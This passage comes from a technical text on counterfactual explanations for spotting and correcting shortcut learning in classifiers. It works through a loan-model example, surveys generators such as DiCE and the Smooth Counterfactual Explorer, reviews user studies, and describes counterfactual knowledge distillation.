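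Proximity still matters, because a copy that differs in everything doesn't show which difference counted. But for this purpose, changing only a few things is more important than keeping each change small. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier places almost exactly between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change would be a faint adjustment to unrelated pixels all over the picture. A clear change to the mouth alone is larger, but a person can understand it.

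Diversity also matters more when the goal is to correct the model, because the counterfactual that reveals the fault may be the second or third nearest. A rejected loan applicant needs only one counterfactual she can act on, and additional ones simply give her a choice.

### Plausible enough to judge

A counterfactual must be plausible enough for a person to tell what its right label is. But plausibility measures often give higher scores to counterfactuals that resemble the training data, and the training data contain the shortcut. Only 5 of the 100 past loan cases are refused applicants from flagged districts. A copy with income 5 and flag 1 therefore lies where the data are sparse, which is why the model should be trained on it.

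Sometimes there are no such examples. Bender and colleagues test generators on tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection, selected to imitate a case where every malignant sample comes from one hospital and every benign sample from another. Benign tissue in the first hospital's style would look implausible if judged by these images alone, but a pathologist could easily label it.

A measure called IM1, which researchers use for images, has a related problem. It needs two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. One, AEₜ, learns from examples of the desired class, and the other, AEₒ, from examples of the original class. The score is

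IM1 = ‖x′ − AEₜ(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AEₒ(x′)‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low value means that the first autoencoder rebuilds the counterfactual better than the second, so the counterfactual looks like a member of the desired class. This is reasonable if the picture is supposed to turn into a member of that class. But take a handwritten 3 that a classifier reads as an 8 because of a patch in the corner. The picture still shows a 3, so the autoencoder for 3s will probably rebuild most of it better, and IM1 will be high. The measure would then count against the false counterfactual, which is the one that exposes the shortcut.

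Bender and colleagues reach a similar view by different reasoning. They argue that a counterfactual that looks poor but correctly shows what the classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. Visual quality and correctness overlap as aims only up to the point where a person can recognise what has changed.

The survey by Jiang and colleagues covers robustness, one form of which is that a counterfactual stays valid after the bank retrains its model. An applicant who has spent a year raising her income to 8 needs the old advice to remain valid. But someone correcting the model wants false counterfactuals to become invalid, since the repaired model should no longer approve the copy with the changed postcode.

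### Generators for tabular data

The method of Wachter and colleagues adjusts the input by following the gradient of the model's score, so it needs a differentiable model and features that can change gradually. A flag can't change gradually, but suppose we let it take any value. We measure distance by dividing each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. The refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is then income 6.5 and flag 0.375. It reaches the threshold, since 3.25 + 0.75 − 4 = 0, but no postcode has a flag of 0.375. Squared distances also favour many small changes over a single large one, which is a reason to add up absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues do.

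They handle features like the flag by fixing the value and running a separate search for each possibility. With the flag fixed at 0, the search returns income 8. With the flag fixed at 1, it returns income 5, because the model already approves this copy. For recourse, one would keep the nearer of the two, but someone correcting the model should look at both. But ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 searches, one for each combination of values.

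DiCE, the generator that Mothilal and Tan included in their comparison with attributions, looks for several counterfactuals at once. For k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ it minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), with Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original. The determinant of K is close to 0 if two counterfactuals are nearly the same and approaches 1 as the counterfactuals move apart. Subtracting it therefore rewards variety. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

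The loan model shows what this adds. Compare two possible answers for the applicant with income 5 and flag 0, using the distances from before:

| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance from the original | Distance between the two | det(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 8, and income 9 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Income 8, and flag 1 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

Both pairs have the same scores and average distances, so the choice depends on the determinant, and DiCE selects the pair that includes the postcode. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) note in *Global Counterfactual Explanations* that the case for diversity in the original work on DiCE was based on recourse. The case seems at least as strong for correction, although diversity alone doesn't guarantee that the k changes will include the fault when a model has hundreds of features.

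Other methods use an exact solver. For a linear model, the approval threshold and the permitted values of each feature can be written as constraints, and an integer program then finds the nearest input that satisfies them all. MACE, another method in the overview by Karimi and colleagues, translates the model into a logical formula. A solver can then determine whether any approved input lies within a given distance, and repeating this with different distances narrows down the nearest counterfactual. Such methods need full access to the model and can be slow for large ones, but they can show that no counterfactual satisfies the constraints, whereas a gradient search that finds nothing may just have got stuck. For example, if the solver holds an applicant's income at 2 and finds no approved copy, then no postcode would have got this applicant the loan.

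Some generators need only the model's outputs. Genetic algorithms keep a population of altered copies of the input, discard the worst, and recombine and mutate the rest. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the input until the model returns a different output for one of them. These methods work for any model, including one that the person correcting it can only query through a supplier's interface.

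Another group of methods, which includes FACE, returns records that already exist in the data. These records are attractive for recourse because a real person has had each profile, so it is certainly plausible. They are of little use for correction because each record already has a label and may already be in the training set. Asking a person to judge it again adds nothing unless the first label was wrong.

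Since so many methods disagree, one can also use several. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes an ensemble that pools the counterfactuals from several good generators and selects among them. The selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single method. For correction, the full pool may be more useful than the selection, because one generator's counterfactuals may reveal a shortcut that another's do not.

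### Images and adversarial examples

Even a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up, a problem that hardly arises with two columns of loan data. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 50,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would change it by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5, although nobody would notice a one per cent change in brightness. Real classifiers aren't linear, but the same kind of change often flips their output too. An input that flips the output for no visible reason is called an adversarial example.

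An adversarial example satisfies the mathematical definition of a counterfactual and is often the nearest one, but it is nearly useless for finding a shortcut. A person can't tell the altered photograph of a gull from the original and rightly gives both the same label. Retraining on the altered copy may make the classifier less sensitive to this sort of noise, but it doesn't show anyone that the classifier relies on the beach in the background.

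Most generators for images therefore use a second model that has learned what real pictures look like. Several recent ones use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Adding noise to an altered picture and letting the diffusion model remove it tends to erase meaningless pixel patterns but keep changes that make sense as part of a picture. DiME and FastDiME add noise to the picture once and then steer the removal of the noise towards the desired class. ACE adds and removes noise at every step of the search. At the end, it uses a technique called RePaint to restore the original pixels wherever the change doesn't seem to be needed.

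Bender and colleagues argue that realistic pictures alone don't solve the problem, because a classifier can have local quirks even among realistic pictures, and a search for the smallest change tends to find them. They also object that these generators have no way to produce diverse results except by being run again with different random numbers.

### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

Their own generator, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), adds remedies for both problems. For a classifier f and a picture x, it works as follows.

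1. SCE first trains a surrogate, a second network f̂ that imitates f but responds more smoothly to changes in the picture. The training uses blends of pictures, softened labels and adversarial examples, and the surrogate has activation functions that avoid abrupt changes in the gradient. Its gradient then reflects how f behaves over a wider area, and the small dips in which a search could get stuck largely disappear.
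2. Starting from a copy z of the picture, SCE adds some noise ε, passes the result through the diffusion model's denoising steps d, and takes a step of size γ against the gradient:

   z ← z − γ ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε).

Because the gradient passes back through the diffusion model, it loses much of what would lead away from realistic pictures. SCE then undoes any part of the step that repeats a change from an earlier counterfactual for the same picture, which makes the counterfactuals diverse. Next, a sparsifier restores the original pixels wherever the change is unimportant. ACE does this once at the end, which can spoil a finished counterfactual, whereas SCE does it after every step, so the whole search stays among sparse changes. Finally, SCE checks the copy with the original classifier f. If the output has flipped clearly enough, the search stops. Otherwise, it returns to the gradient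 step.

SCE then locks the changes it has found so far and starts again from the original picture. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removed the bow tie. The lock rules out the bow tie in the next round, and the sparsifier favours removing either the hat or the background, but not both. SCE seldom finds more than one or two distinct counterfactuals for a picture. Finally, it groups the changes from all pictures by direction, averages them within each group, and ranks counterfactuals from the group with the largest average change first.

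Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on classifiers with known shortcuts. In one set of face photographs, a small copyright tag correlated with smiling. In an artificial set of squares on plain backgrounds, the classifier had learned to use the brightness of the background when it should have used the brightness of the square. The third set was the tissue images from two hospitals. To detect adversarial examples, they trained a new imitation of each classifier and checked whether its output flipped too. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of pictures for which the generator flipped the classifier's output, and the second is the percentage of those flips that also flipped the imitation's output.

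| Generator | Faces with tag | Squares | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 / 55.9 | 3.4 / 100.0 | 56.5 / 29.2 |
| DiME | 88.5 / 12.4 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 93.0 / 44.6 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 / 14.8 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 77.5 / 60.0 |
| SCE | 94.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 96.1 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

A high flip rate means little if few of the flips are confirmed. DiME flipped the output for 88.5% of the faces, but the imitation confirmed only about one in eight of those flips, or 11% of all the faces. SCE had confirmed flips for 94% of the faces. Its advantage was much smaller on the tissue images, where it had confirmed flips for 53%, compared with 46.5% for FastDiME.

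The comparison may also favour SCE. SCE follows the gradient of one imitation of the classifier, and the check for adversarial examples uses another, so its counterfactuals may pass the check more easily for that reason alone. On ordinary face photographs without a tag, ACE did best on this check for smiling, with 98.0% of flips confirmed against 92.6% for SCE.

Another measure, more relevant to correcting a model, divides how often the counterfactuals change the feature that dominates the classifier's output by how often that feature actually dominates. In the squares, the dominant feature is the background, which is the shortcut. SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%. Someone using DiME on this classifier could have looked at many counterfactuals without discovering its reliance on the background. On the tissue images, however, FastDiME scored 64.5%, nearly the same as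 SCE's 64.8%.

Bender and colleagues tested SCE on the squares with one part removed at a time to see which parts matter. Without the smooth surrogate, the generator flipped the output for only 2% of the pictures. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5%, and the imitation confirmed only 41.4% of those flips. Removing the lock lowered the diversity score from 95.5% to 7.4%. Removing the sparsifier lowered it to 6.5%, presumably because counterfactuals that change everything at once resemble each other. Squares with four varying properties are a very simple test, and the parts may contribute differently on real photographs.

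The real photographs do show why diversity is useful. SCE flipped the output of a blond-hair classifier by changing the hair colour, but also by making the face look more male or female. A single counterfactual with darker hair would have suggested that the classifier was working properly. The choice of generator also affects how much a model improves after correction, an effect Bender and colleagues measured separately.

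### Pockets far from the data, and models that mislead

Flexible models for tabular data can also make predictions that no training example supports. Suppose a more complicated loan model approved applicants with incomes between 5.1 and 5.2 in unflagged districts, although no past case supported this. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant with income 5 would then be an income of 5.1. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual unjustified. They consider a counterfactual justified only if an unbroken chain of nearby points, all put in the new class by the model, connects it to a training example of that class.

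The income of 5.1 is useless as advice, since the next version of the model will probably not have this pocket. The pocket is still an error, and labelling the copy "refuse" would help to remove it. But few applicants fall into the pocket, and the search will have stopped before it reached the postcode, so a corrector would do better to use people's time on justified counterfactuals first.

This criterion also suits correction better than measures of how densely the data surround a counterfactual. The copy with income 5 and flag 1 may have few neighbours, but it is justified, because the model keeps approving it as we raise its income step by step, and we soon reach one of the 45 applicants from flagged districts who rightly got a loan. The copy also shows that the model relies on postcodes, which affects many applicants.

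A model's developer can also exploit weaknesses in the search. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack and colleagues (2021) trained models that appear to treat two groups alike when an auditor compares how much each group's inputs must change to reach a counterfactual. After a slight change to the input, chosen during training, the same search finds a much closer counterfactual for members of one group. This works because a small change in where a gradient search starts can greatly change where it ends.

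Someone repairing their own model has no reason to deceive themselves in this way, but the instability can also affect models that weren't built to deceive. Starting the search from several random points, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, gives some protection. For small models an exact solver is safer, since its answer doesn't depend on a starting point.

### From single inputs to patterns

Even a perfect generator explains one input at a time. Ley and colleagues warn that a single counterfactual may suggest that a credit model isn't biased against a protected group even when the model is biased across applicants as a whole. They doubt that generating many counterfactuals and aggregating them would be computationally feasible or even accurate, because most methods solve a new optimisation problem for every input. In a correction loop, the counterfactuals would also have to be generated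 again whenever the model changes.

An alternative, Actionable Recourse Summaries (AReS), searches for rules that describe how to flip the output for whole groups. Each rule consists of a group, a condition and a change. For the loan model, a rule might be "among applicants with incomes from 4 to 8, if the flag is 0, change it to 1". AReS assembles candidate rules from conditions that are frequent in the data. It then picks a small set that flips the output for as many refused applicants as possible, with changes that are easy to make. The user can also specify the groups, for instance to compare what men and women would have to change.

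With such a rule, a person can see in one line what they might otherwise have to piece together from dozens of altered applications. It also partly answers Wachter and colleagues' doubt about uncovering systematic bias through single decisions. But a preference for low costs can hide the postcode's role here too, so anyone correcting the model would have to set the costs with that in mind.

AReS also has trouble with continuous features such as income, which it must divide into intervals. Wide intervals lead to unrealistic changes, and narrow ones make the search very slow. Ley and colleagues sped up the search by discarding unpromising candidates early and building the last part of each rule directly from the data. Within five minutes, their version flipped the output for as large a share of refused applicants as the original did in 45 minutes on German-Credit and in over 18 hours on a home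 loan dataset with only continuous features. They tested the rules only as recourse, so we don't know how well people would recognise a fault in them.

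## Asking a person to judge the counterfactuals

After a generator produces a counterfactual, a person has to give an answer about it that a training algorithm can use. What the model can learn depends on the question the person is asked. In the earlier loan example, the model refuses an applicant with income 5 and flag 0 but approves a copy with flag 1.

### What to ask

The most direct question is "Has the correct label changed?" As before, the loan officer says no, and this false counterfactual is added to the training data with the label "refuse". The officer would probably say yes to a copy with income 8, which would mark it as a true counterfactual. Retraining on a true counterfactual changes little, because the model already gives it the right label.

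A single "no" doesn't identify which feature was at fault. Suppose the model uses a logistic function to turn its score into a probability of approval p, and training reduces the log loss in steps of size η. Each example changes a feature's weight by η(y − p) times the feature's value, where y is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The copy with income 5 and flag 1 has a score of 0.5, so p is 0.62. Labelling it "refuse" lowers the weight of income five times as much as the weight of the flag.

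The officer also judges a copy of an approved applicant with income 7, in which the generator has changed the flag from 1 to 0. The model rejects this copy (score −0.5, p = 0.38), but the officer says it should still be approved.

| Judged copy | Correct label | Change in income's weight | Change in the flag's weight | Change in the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 5, flag 1 | Refuse | −3.10η | −0.62η | −0.62η |
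| Income 7, flag 0 | Approve | +4.34η | 0 | +0.62η |
| Both together | | +1.24η | −0.62η | 0 |

The two answers together move weight from the postcode to income, which neither does alone, so the officer should judge copies of both approved and refused applicants.

Approved applicants also reveal faults that refused ones can't. Suppose the officers would lend to anyone with an income of 6 or more, but the model wrongly refuses everyone without the flag whose income lies between 6 and 8. An officer would say "yes" to the refused applicant's copy with income 8, which doesn't reveal the fault. For an approved applicant with income 9 and no flag, the nearest refused copy has an income just under 8, and the officer would object to that refusal.

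Asking "Which change should not have mattered?" is more useful when several features have changed at once. In the earlier X-ray example, a radiologist asked only about the label has no reason to mention the hospital's mark, but one asked about the changes can object to it. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) count cases like this, where an expert agrees with the model's output but rejects the reason for it, among the less common kinds of human input. The answer names a feature, so one could use it in a gradient penalty or to make edited copies as CAIPI does, with the same drawbacks as when people correct attributions.

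Asking the officer "Is this a realistic case?" mainly tests the generator. If a copy has a flag of 0.375, the officer can answer "no", and nobody has to guess its label. But people may also answer "no" because a case is rare, and a refused applicant from a flagged district is rare in the bank's data. It would be safer to ask whether the officer can tell what the right decision is.

### Feedback that changes only the explanation

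Many systems that let people respond to counterfactuals never change the model. In *FCE* (Suffian, Graziani and colleagues, 2022), a loan applicant specifies which features may change and within what limits. FCE creates altered copies of the application within those limits and returns the nearest ones that the classifier approves. An expert then judges whether the suggestions are feasible.

In one of their examples, a 62-year-old applicant allows six features to change, including her work experience, within a range of 36 to 45 years, and her income, within a range of 183 to 200. FCE's counterfactual has 40 years of experience, an income of 195, higher card spending, a mortgage and two new banking products. The applicant's experience rises by four years while her age stays at 62, so limits on single features don't guarantee a realistic case. Across 100 test cases, 84% of the counterfactuals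 passed the expert's check.

*Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024) developed this into a method that changes one, two or three features at a time. On five datasets, UFCE's counterfactuals were closer to the original, changed fewer features and were more often feasible than those of DiCE and another recourse method. The researchers simulated the users' limits and did not test the explanations on people.

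When UFCE changes two features, it picks a value for one and predicts the other with a model trained on the data. This makes sense for recourse, but better-off applicants in the loan data mostly live in flagged districts, so a counterfactual that raises income would tend to add the flag too. An officer couldn't tell whether the income or the flag had changed the decision.

De Toni and colleagues learn what each action costs a particular person. Their method, PEAR, models the cost of changing feature k from sₖ to s′ₖ as

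C = wₖ |s′ₖ − sₖ| + Σⱼ wⱼₖ sⱼ,

where the sum covers other features that make the change easier or harder. A manager may find it easier to get a raise than a junior employee, for instance. PEAR starts with a probability distribution over the weights w. It shows the person two to four ways of reaching the desired decision, chosen so that the answer will be informative, and asks which one they prefer. It then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and repeats the process. After a few questions, its suggestions cost up to 50% less than those of methods that ignore individual preferences.

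If the refused applicant would rather raise her income to 8 than move to a flagged district, PEAR infers that moving would be harder for her. Her choice doesn't show whether a bank should consider her postcode. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes an interface built on this approach, in which users can express preferences only about the features that the algorithm has selected.

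These systems are interactive because the explanation responds to the user. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, distinguish this from interactive machine learning, where people take part in training the model. Fitting the explanation to the user can hide faults that people need to see to correct the model. If the applicant rules out moving house, the system will only tell her to raise her income, and her explanation won't show that the model still favours flagged postcodes.

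### Replying with a counterfactual

People can also supply counterfactuals themselves. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, had people rewrite texts. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) applies this idea to an agent that learns by acting. In TAMER, an existing method, the agent takes an action a in a situation s, and a person replies with +1 or −1. The agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the reply, and always takes the action with the highest predicted reply.

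Karalus and Lindner let the teacher add a counterfactual to a negative reply. It either names a better action for the same situation or describes a situation in which the action would have been right. These counterfactuals change the teacher's verdict, whereas the ones discussed so far change the model's output. The agent then minimises

(H(s, a) − f)² + (H(s′, a′) − f′)² + max(0, cos(E(s, a), E(s′, a′))),

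where f is the reply to what the agent did, and s′, a′ and f′ are the situation, action and reply in the counterfactual. E is the network's internal representation of a situation and an action. The last term pushes the representations of the bad case and the good case apart.

Karalus and Lindner tested this on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid. The teacher was a program that had already learned the task. Agents that received better actions learned faster than with plain TAMER, especially early in training, while alternative situations gave less consistent results. The paper shows the gain in curves and doesn't give a single number for it. Better actions still helped when the teacher replied less often or when some of its feedback was random, but alternative situations did not work well with random feedback.

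Counterfactuals also helped more than additional correct examples unrelated to what the agent had just done. However, Karalus and Lindner switched off the last term of the loss for the unrelated examples, so part of the difference may come from that term. They also did not measure how much extra effort counterfactuals would require from a human teacher.

Results with people are also likely to differ because of how people imagine alternatives. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) summarises psychological research suggesting that they tend to change events that are recent, exceptional or under someone's control. A loan officer explaining a refusal may well think of a higher income and never mention the postcode. A generator that searches the model doesn't have this tendency, although it can miss other changes.

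Dix and colleagues describe a skeptical learning system called FRANK. When a user's label seems to contradict an earlier one, FRANK shows the user a very similar example with a different label. The user can then keep the new label, change it or correct the old one. Dix and colleagues propose letting the user also explain the difference, for example by saying that property A is much larger in one case. The system could then require the model to use A for cases like these. They have not tested this, and they point out that splitting the explanation into a separate reason for each case would lose what the two cases have in common.

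Such challenges could catch careless answers, but they could also undermine the corrections that matter most. Suppose the officer chooses "refuse" for the copy with income 5 and flag 1, and the system responds by showing an approved applicant with income 6 and flag 1. The two look similar partly because they share a postcode. If the officer changes the label to "approve", the bank loses a correct judgement about the shortcut.

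### What people learn from counterfactuals

A person can label an altered loan application without understanding the model, but they need some idea of what the model is doing to say which change should not have mattered or to decide which cases to examine next. Several experiments have tested whether counterfactuals give people this understanding.

Kuhl and colleagues used a game they had introduced in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022). Players feed five kinds of plant to a group of aliens and try to make the group grow. Growth increases with the amount of plant 2, but only if the aliens also get one or two units of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. After every two feedings, players see how a different choice would have led to a better result. In a first experiment, players who saw these counterfactuals did better than players who got no explanation.

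The later experiment had 100 participants. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only counterfactuals that occurred in the training data, which the researchers treated as plausible. Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals, although the researchers had expected the plausible ones to work better. The two groups rated the explanations similarly. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles the original, whether or not it occurs in the data. This supports showing the officer copies with few changes, even if they match none of the bank's applicants. But the game had no shortcut to find, so the experiment doesn't address the risk that the closest counterfactual leaves the shortcut out.

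Letting people control the generator might reduce that risk. Kölmel and colleagues gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a classifier used five neutrally named features, two of which had no effect on the outcome. They could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group had fixed settings, another had random settings, and a third could choose which features were likely to change and exclude some.

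| Average score | Fixed | Random | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, tested (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Understanding, self-reported (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Control didn't improve people's scores for understanding, but scores were high in all groups, so the task may have been too easy to show a benefit. Control also made the task more frustrating, and differences between the settings accounted for about a third of the variation in frustration (η² = 0.33). People with control excluded features in 33% of the possible instances, compared with 14% under random settings, probably to make the task simpler. Someone who does this while looking for a shortcut the model has learned may exclude the feature that would reveal it.

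Involving users had better results in an experiment by Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*. Of 101 participants, 70 provided usable data. The control group had 24 of these, and the other 46 received explanations from UFCE or DiCE. UFCE improved task performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust. Its users also relied on the suggestions significantly more than DiCE's users did. The loss of almost a third of the participants weakens the comparison. Greater reliance also may not help correction, which depends on people being willing to disagree with the model.

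According to Kölmel and colleagues, Byrne's research on human reasoning shows that counterfactuals prompt people to think about causes. This should help people see what drives a model's outputs, but it also suggests another risk. A person who reads "with a different postcode, she would have got the loan" may look for reasons why postcodes matter to repayment. The bank can reduce this risk by having the officer label the copy before seeing the model's decision.

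### Finding the biases of an image classifier

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested more directly whether people can find a model's faults. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. The kinds differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also correlated with its kind, while the background and the animal's posture were not. Changing each feature separately confirmed that the classifier relied most on leg position, then on colour, then on shape.

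Participants saw one of three displays and judged whether each feature was relevant to the classifier. The first was a simple grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output. The second showed counterfactuals, each as a row of pictures in which one animal gradually turned into the other. To make these, the researchers used a reversible network. They shifted its internal representation of a picture in the direction that changes the classifier's score, then ran the network backwards to turn the result into a picture. The third display showed concepts, which are patterns that the classifier responds to, by highlighting regions of example pictures.

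The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 71 people who saw the grid and the 62 who saw counterfactuals.

| Feature | Correct answer | Grid | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| All features | | 80.8 | 84.5 |

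The overall difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.44, effect size r = 0.09). Counterfactuals helped people notice the colour bias, which was the hardest to see in the grid, but they also led more people to suspect the background. The differences for leg position, colour and background were significant, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

The false alarms came from the generator, which changed the background about a tenth as much as it changed the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, and the other 9 thought the change was too small to matter. A generator that undoes unimportant changes, as SCE does, might prevent some of these errors.

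For someone correcting the model, missing the colour bias is the more serious mistake. Telling a classifier to ignore a background it hardly uses will usually do little harm, but a bias that nobody notices stays in the model. Many people who missed the colour bias expected every picture to fit the pattern, and dismissed colour because both kinds of animal came in both colours. Instructions could warn people that a classifier may rely on a feature without following it every time.

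The 59 people who saw concepts were right only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing (r = 0.78 compared with the grid). Like heat maps, highlighted regions can't separate an animal's colour from its shape. The result is only indirect evidence for preferring counterfactuals to attributions, because no group in the experiment saw attributions. The experiments by Kuhl, Kölmel and Suffian had no such group either.

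### Time, disagreement and wrong answers

Judging counterfactuals takes time. Suffian and colleagues report that checking FCE's suggestions for 100 applicants took a few hours a day over a couple of days. If that means three hours a day for two days, the expert checked about 17 applicants an hour, some with several counterfactuals each. In the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, people with fixed settings averaged 65 seconds per case, or about 55 cases an hour, though they were exploring the model rather than labelling copies. At these rates, the 80 judgements that balanced the loan data would take one and a half to five hours. Ordinary labelling can be much faster. The label-only group in the EluciDebug experiment labelled messages at a rate of about 360 an hour.

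Experts will probably disagree more about true counterfactuals than about copies that expose the postcode shortcut. A true counterfactual often lies close to the point where the right decision changes, so two careful officers may reach different conclusions about an income of 6. A copy that exposes the shortcut can lie far from that point. For example, every officer would refuse an applicant with an income of 4.5, whatever her postcode, but the model approves her if she has the flag. The bank could therefore start with the copies on which officers agree with each other but not with the model, and leave borderline cases out of the training data.

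Too much trust in the model is more dangerous than random carelessness, because occasional mistakes don't ruin the correction. With 80 correct judgements, the postcode rule is right in 90 of the 180 training cases. If officers wrongly side with the model on 8 of the copies, the rule is right in 98 cases, or 54%, and is still little help in fitting the training data. But if they always side with the model, the rule is right in 170 cases, or 94%. That is higher than the 90% in the original data, so the feedback would have strengthened the shortcut.

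Having several people judge each copy reduces mistakes from carelessness. If each officer is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right 97% of the time, but this takes three times as many judgments. A majority vote doesn't help if all three trust the model too much. Training and screening can help prevent misunderstandings. Sixt and colleagues showed participants three short videos, tested their comprehension and excluded anyone who failed twice. They later removed 48 of the 240 people who completed the study, because their written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

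An algorithm can also allow for errors by treating answers as uncertain evidence. PEAR does this when it updates its estimate of a user's preferences, so one odd choice doesn't determine the estimate. Dix and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight to explanations from people with more expertise. For the loan model, if officers are wrong about one time in ten, one could replace the label "refuse" with a 10% probability of approval. This limits the effect of a single mistake, but it requires an estimate of how often the officers are wrong. The bank could get that estimate by including some cases whose correct decision it already knows.

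## Turning judged counterfactuals into training data for image classifiers

A loan officer's verdict on a counterfactual changes nothing until an algorithm retrains the model on it. For image classifiers, there is a method designed for this step called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which a group in Berlin has been developing since 2023. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, to reproduce the judgements of a teacher. In CFKD, the student is the faulty classifier, and the teacher judges the student's own counterfactuals. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the method and test it on five datasets. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.)

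### The procedure

CFKD needs a trained classifier, its training data, a generator and a teacher. It repeats the following steps:

1. For each picture, the generator makes a counterfactual that the classifier puts in a different class.
2. The teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that really determines the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the counterfactual is false, and the algorithm adds it to the training data with the original picture's label.
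4. The algorithm retrains the classifier on the enlarged data.

After the last round, the algorithm keeps the version of the classifier whose counterfactuals the teacher accepted most often.

Descriptions of the method differ on what to do with true counterfactuals. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CFKD, also adds these to the training data, with the new label. The text of the 2025 paper repeats this rule, but its printed algorithm adds only false counterfactuals. The paper's description of the teachers fits the algorithm better, because human teachers can incorporate or discard a counterfactual, and the main artificial teacher discards every counterfactual on which it agrees with the classifier.

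Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, later justified discarding true counterfactuals by arguing that they typically fall into groups that are already large, so adding them would worsen the imbalance. This is plausible for a classifier that relies almost entirely on the shortcut. Suppose a classifier recognises smiles only by a copyright tag. Changing the mouth alone doesn't flip its output, so a true counterfactual has to change both the mouth and the tag. It turns a serious face without a tag into a smiling face with one, and the training data already contain plenty of those.

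The loan model is different because it also uses income. For the refused applicant with income 5 and no flag, the true counterfactual has income 8 and still no flag. With the label "approve", it would join a group of only five members, so discarding it loses a useful example.

Adding only false counterfactuals also limits the damage from officers who always agree with the model. These officers never reject a copy, so their answers add nothing to the training data. If the bank added every copy, their answers would strengthen the postcode shortcut.

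### Retraining on the loan cases

In the earlier loan example, officers judged 80 copies of past cases, each with only the flag changed. The right decision for each copy was the same as for the original case, so the copy keeps the original label.

| Group | Past cases | Added copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, flag 1 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Approve, flag 0 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Refuse, flag 1 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
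| Refuse, flag 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

In the past cases, the right decision was "approve" for 90% of applicants with the flag and 10% of those without it. In the enlarged data, that share is 50% for both groups. A logistic model with the flag as its only feature would give it a weight of ln((45 × 45) / (5 × 5)) = 4.39 if trained on the past cases, and 0 if trained on the enlarged data. Income is still useful, because each copy has the same income and correct decision as its original.

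The first corrections have the largest effect. With 10 copies of each kind instead of 40, the flag's weight would be ln((45 × 45) / (15 × 15)) = 2.20, which is half the original. If the bank kept adding copies after the groups were equal, the flag would begin to count against applicants who have it. The loop partly protects against this, because a model that ignores the flag no longer produces counterfactuals in which only the flag has changed.

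The bank could also balance the groups by repeating each example in the two small groups nine times. But the model would then train repeatedly on the same five refused applicants with the flag, and a flexible model could memorise them. The counterfactuals add 40 different incomes to that group. Bender and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that only give more weight to existing examples.

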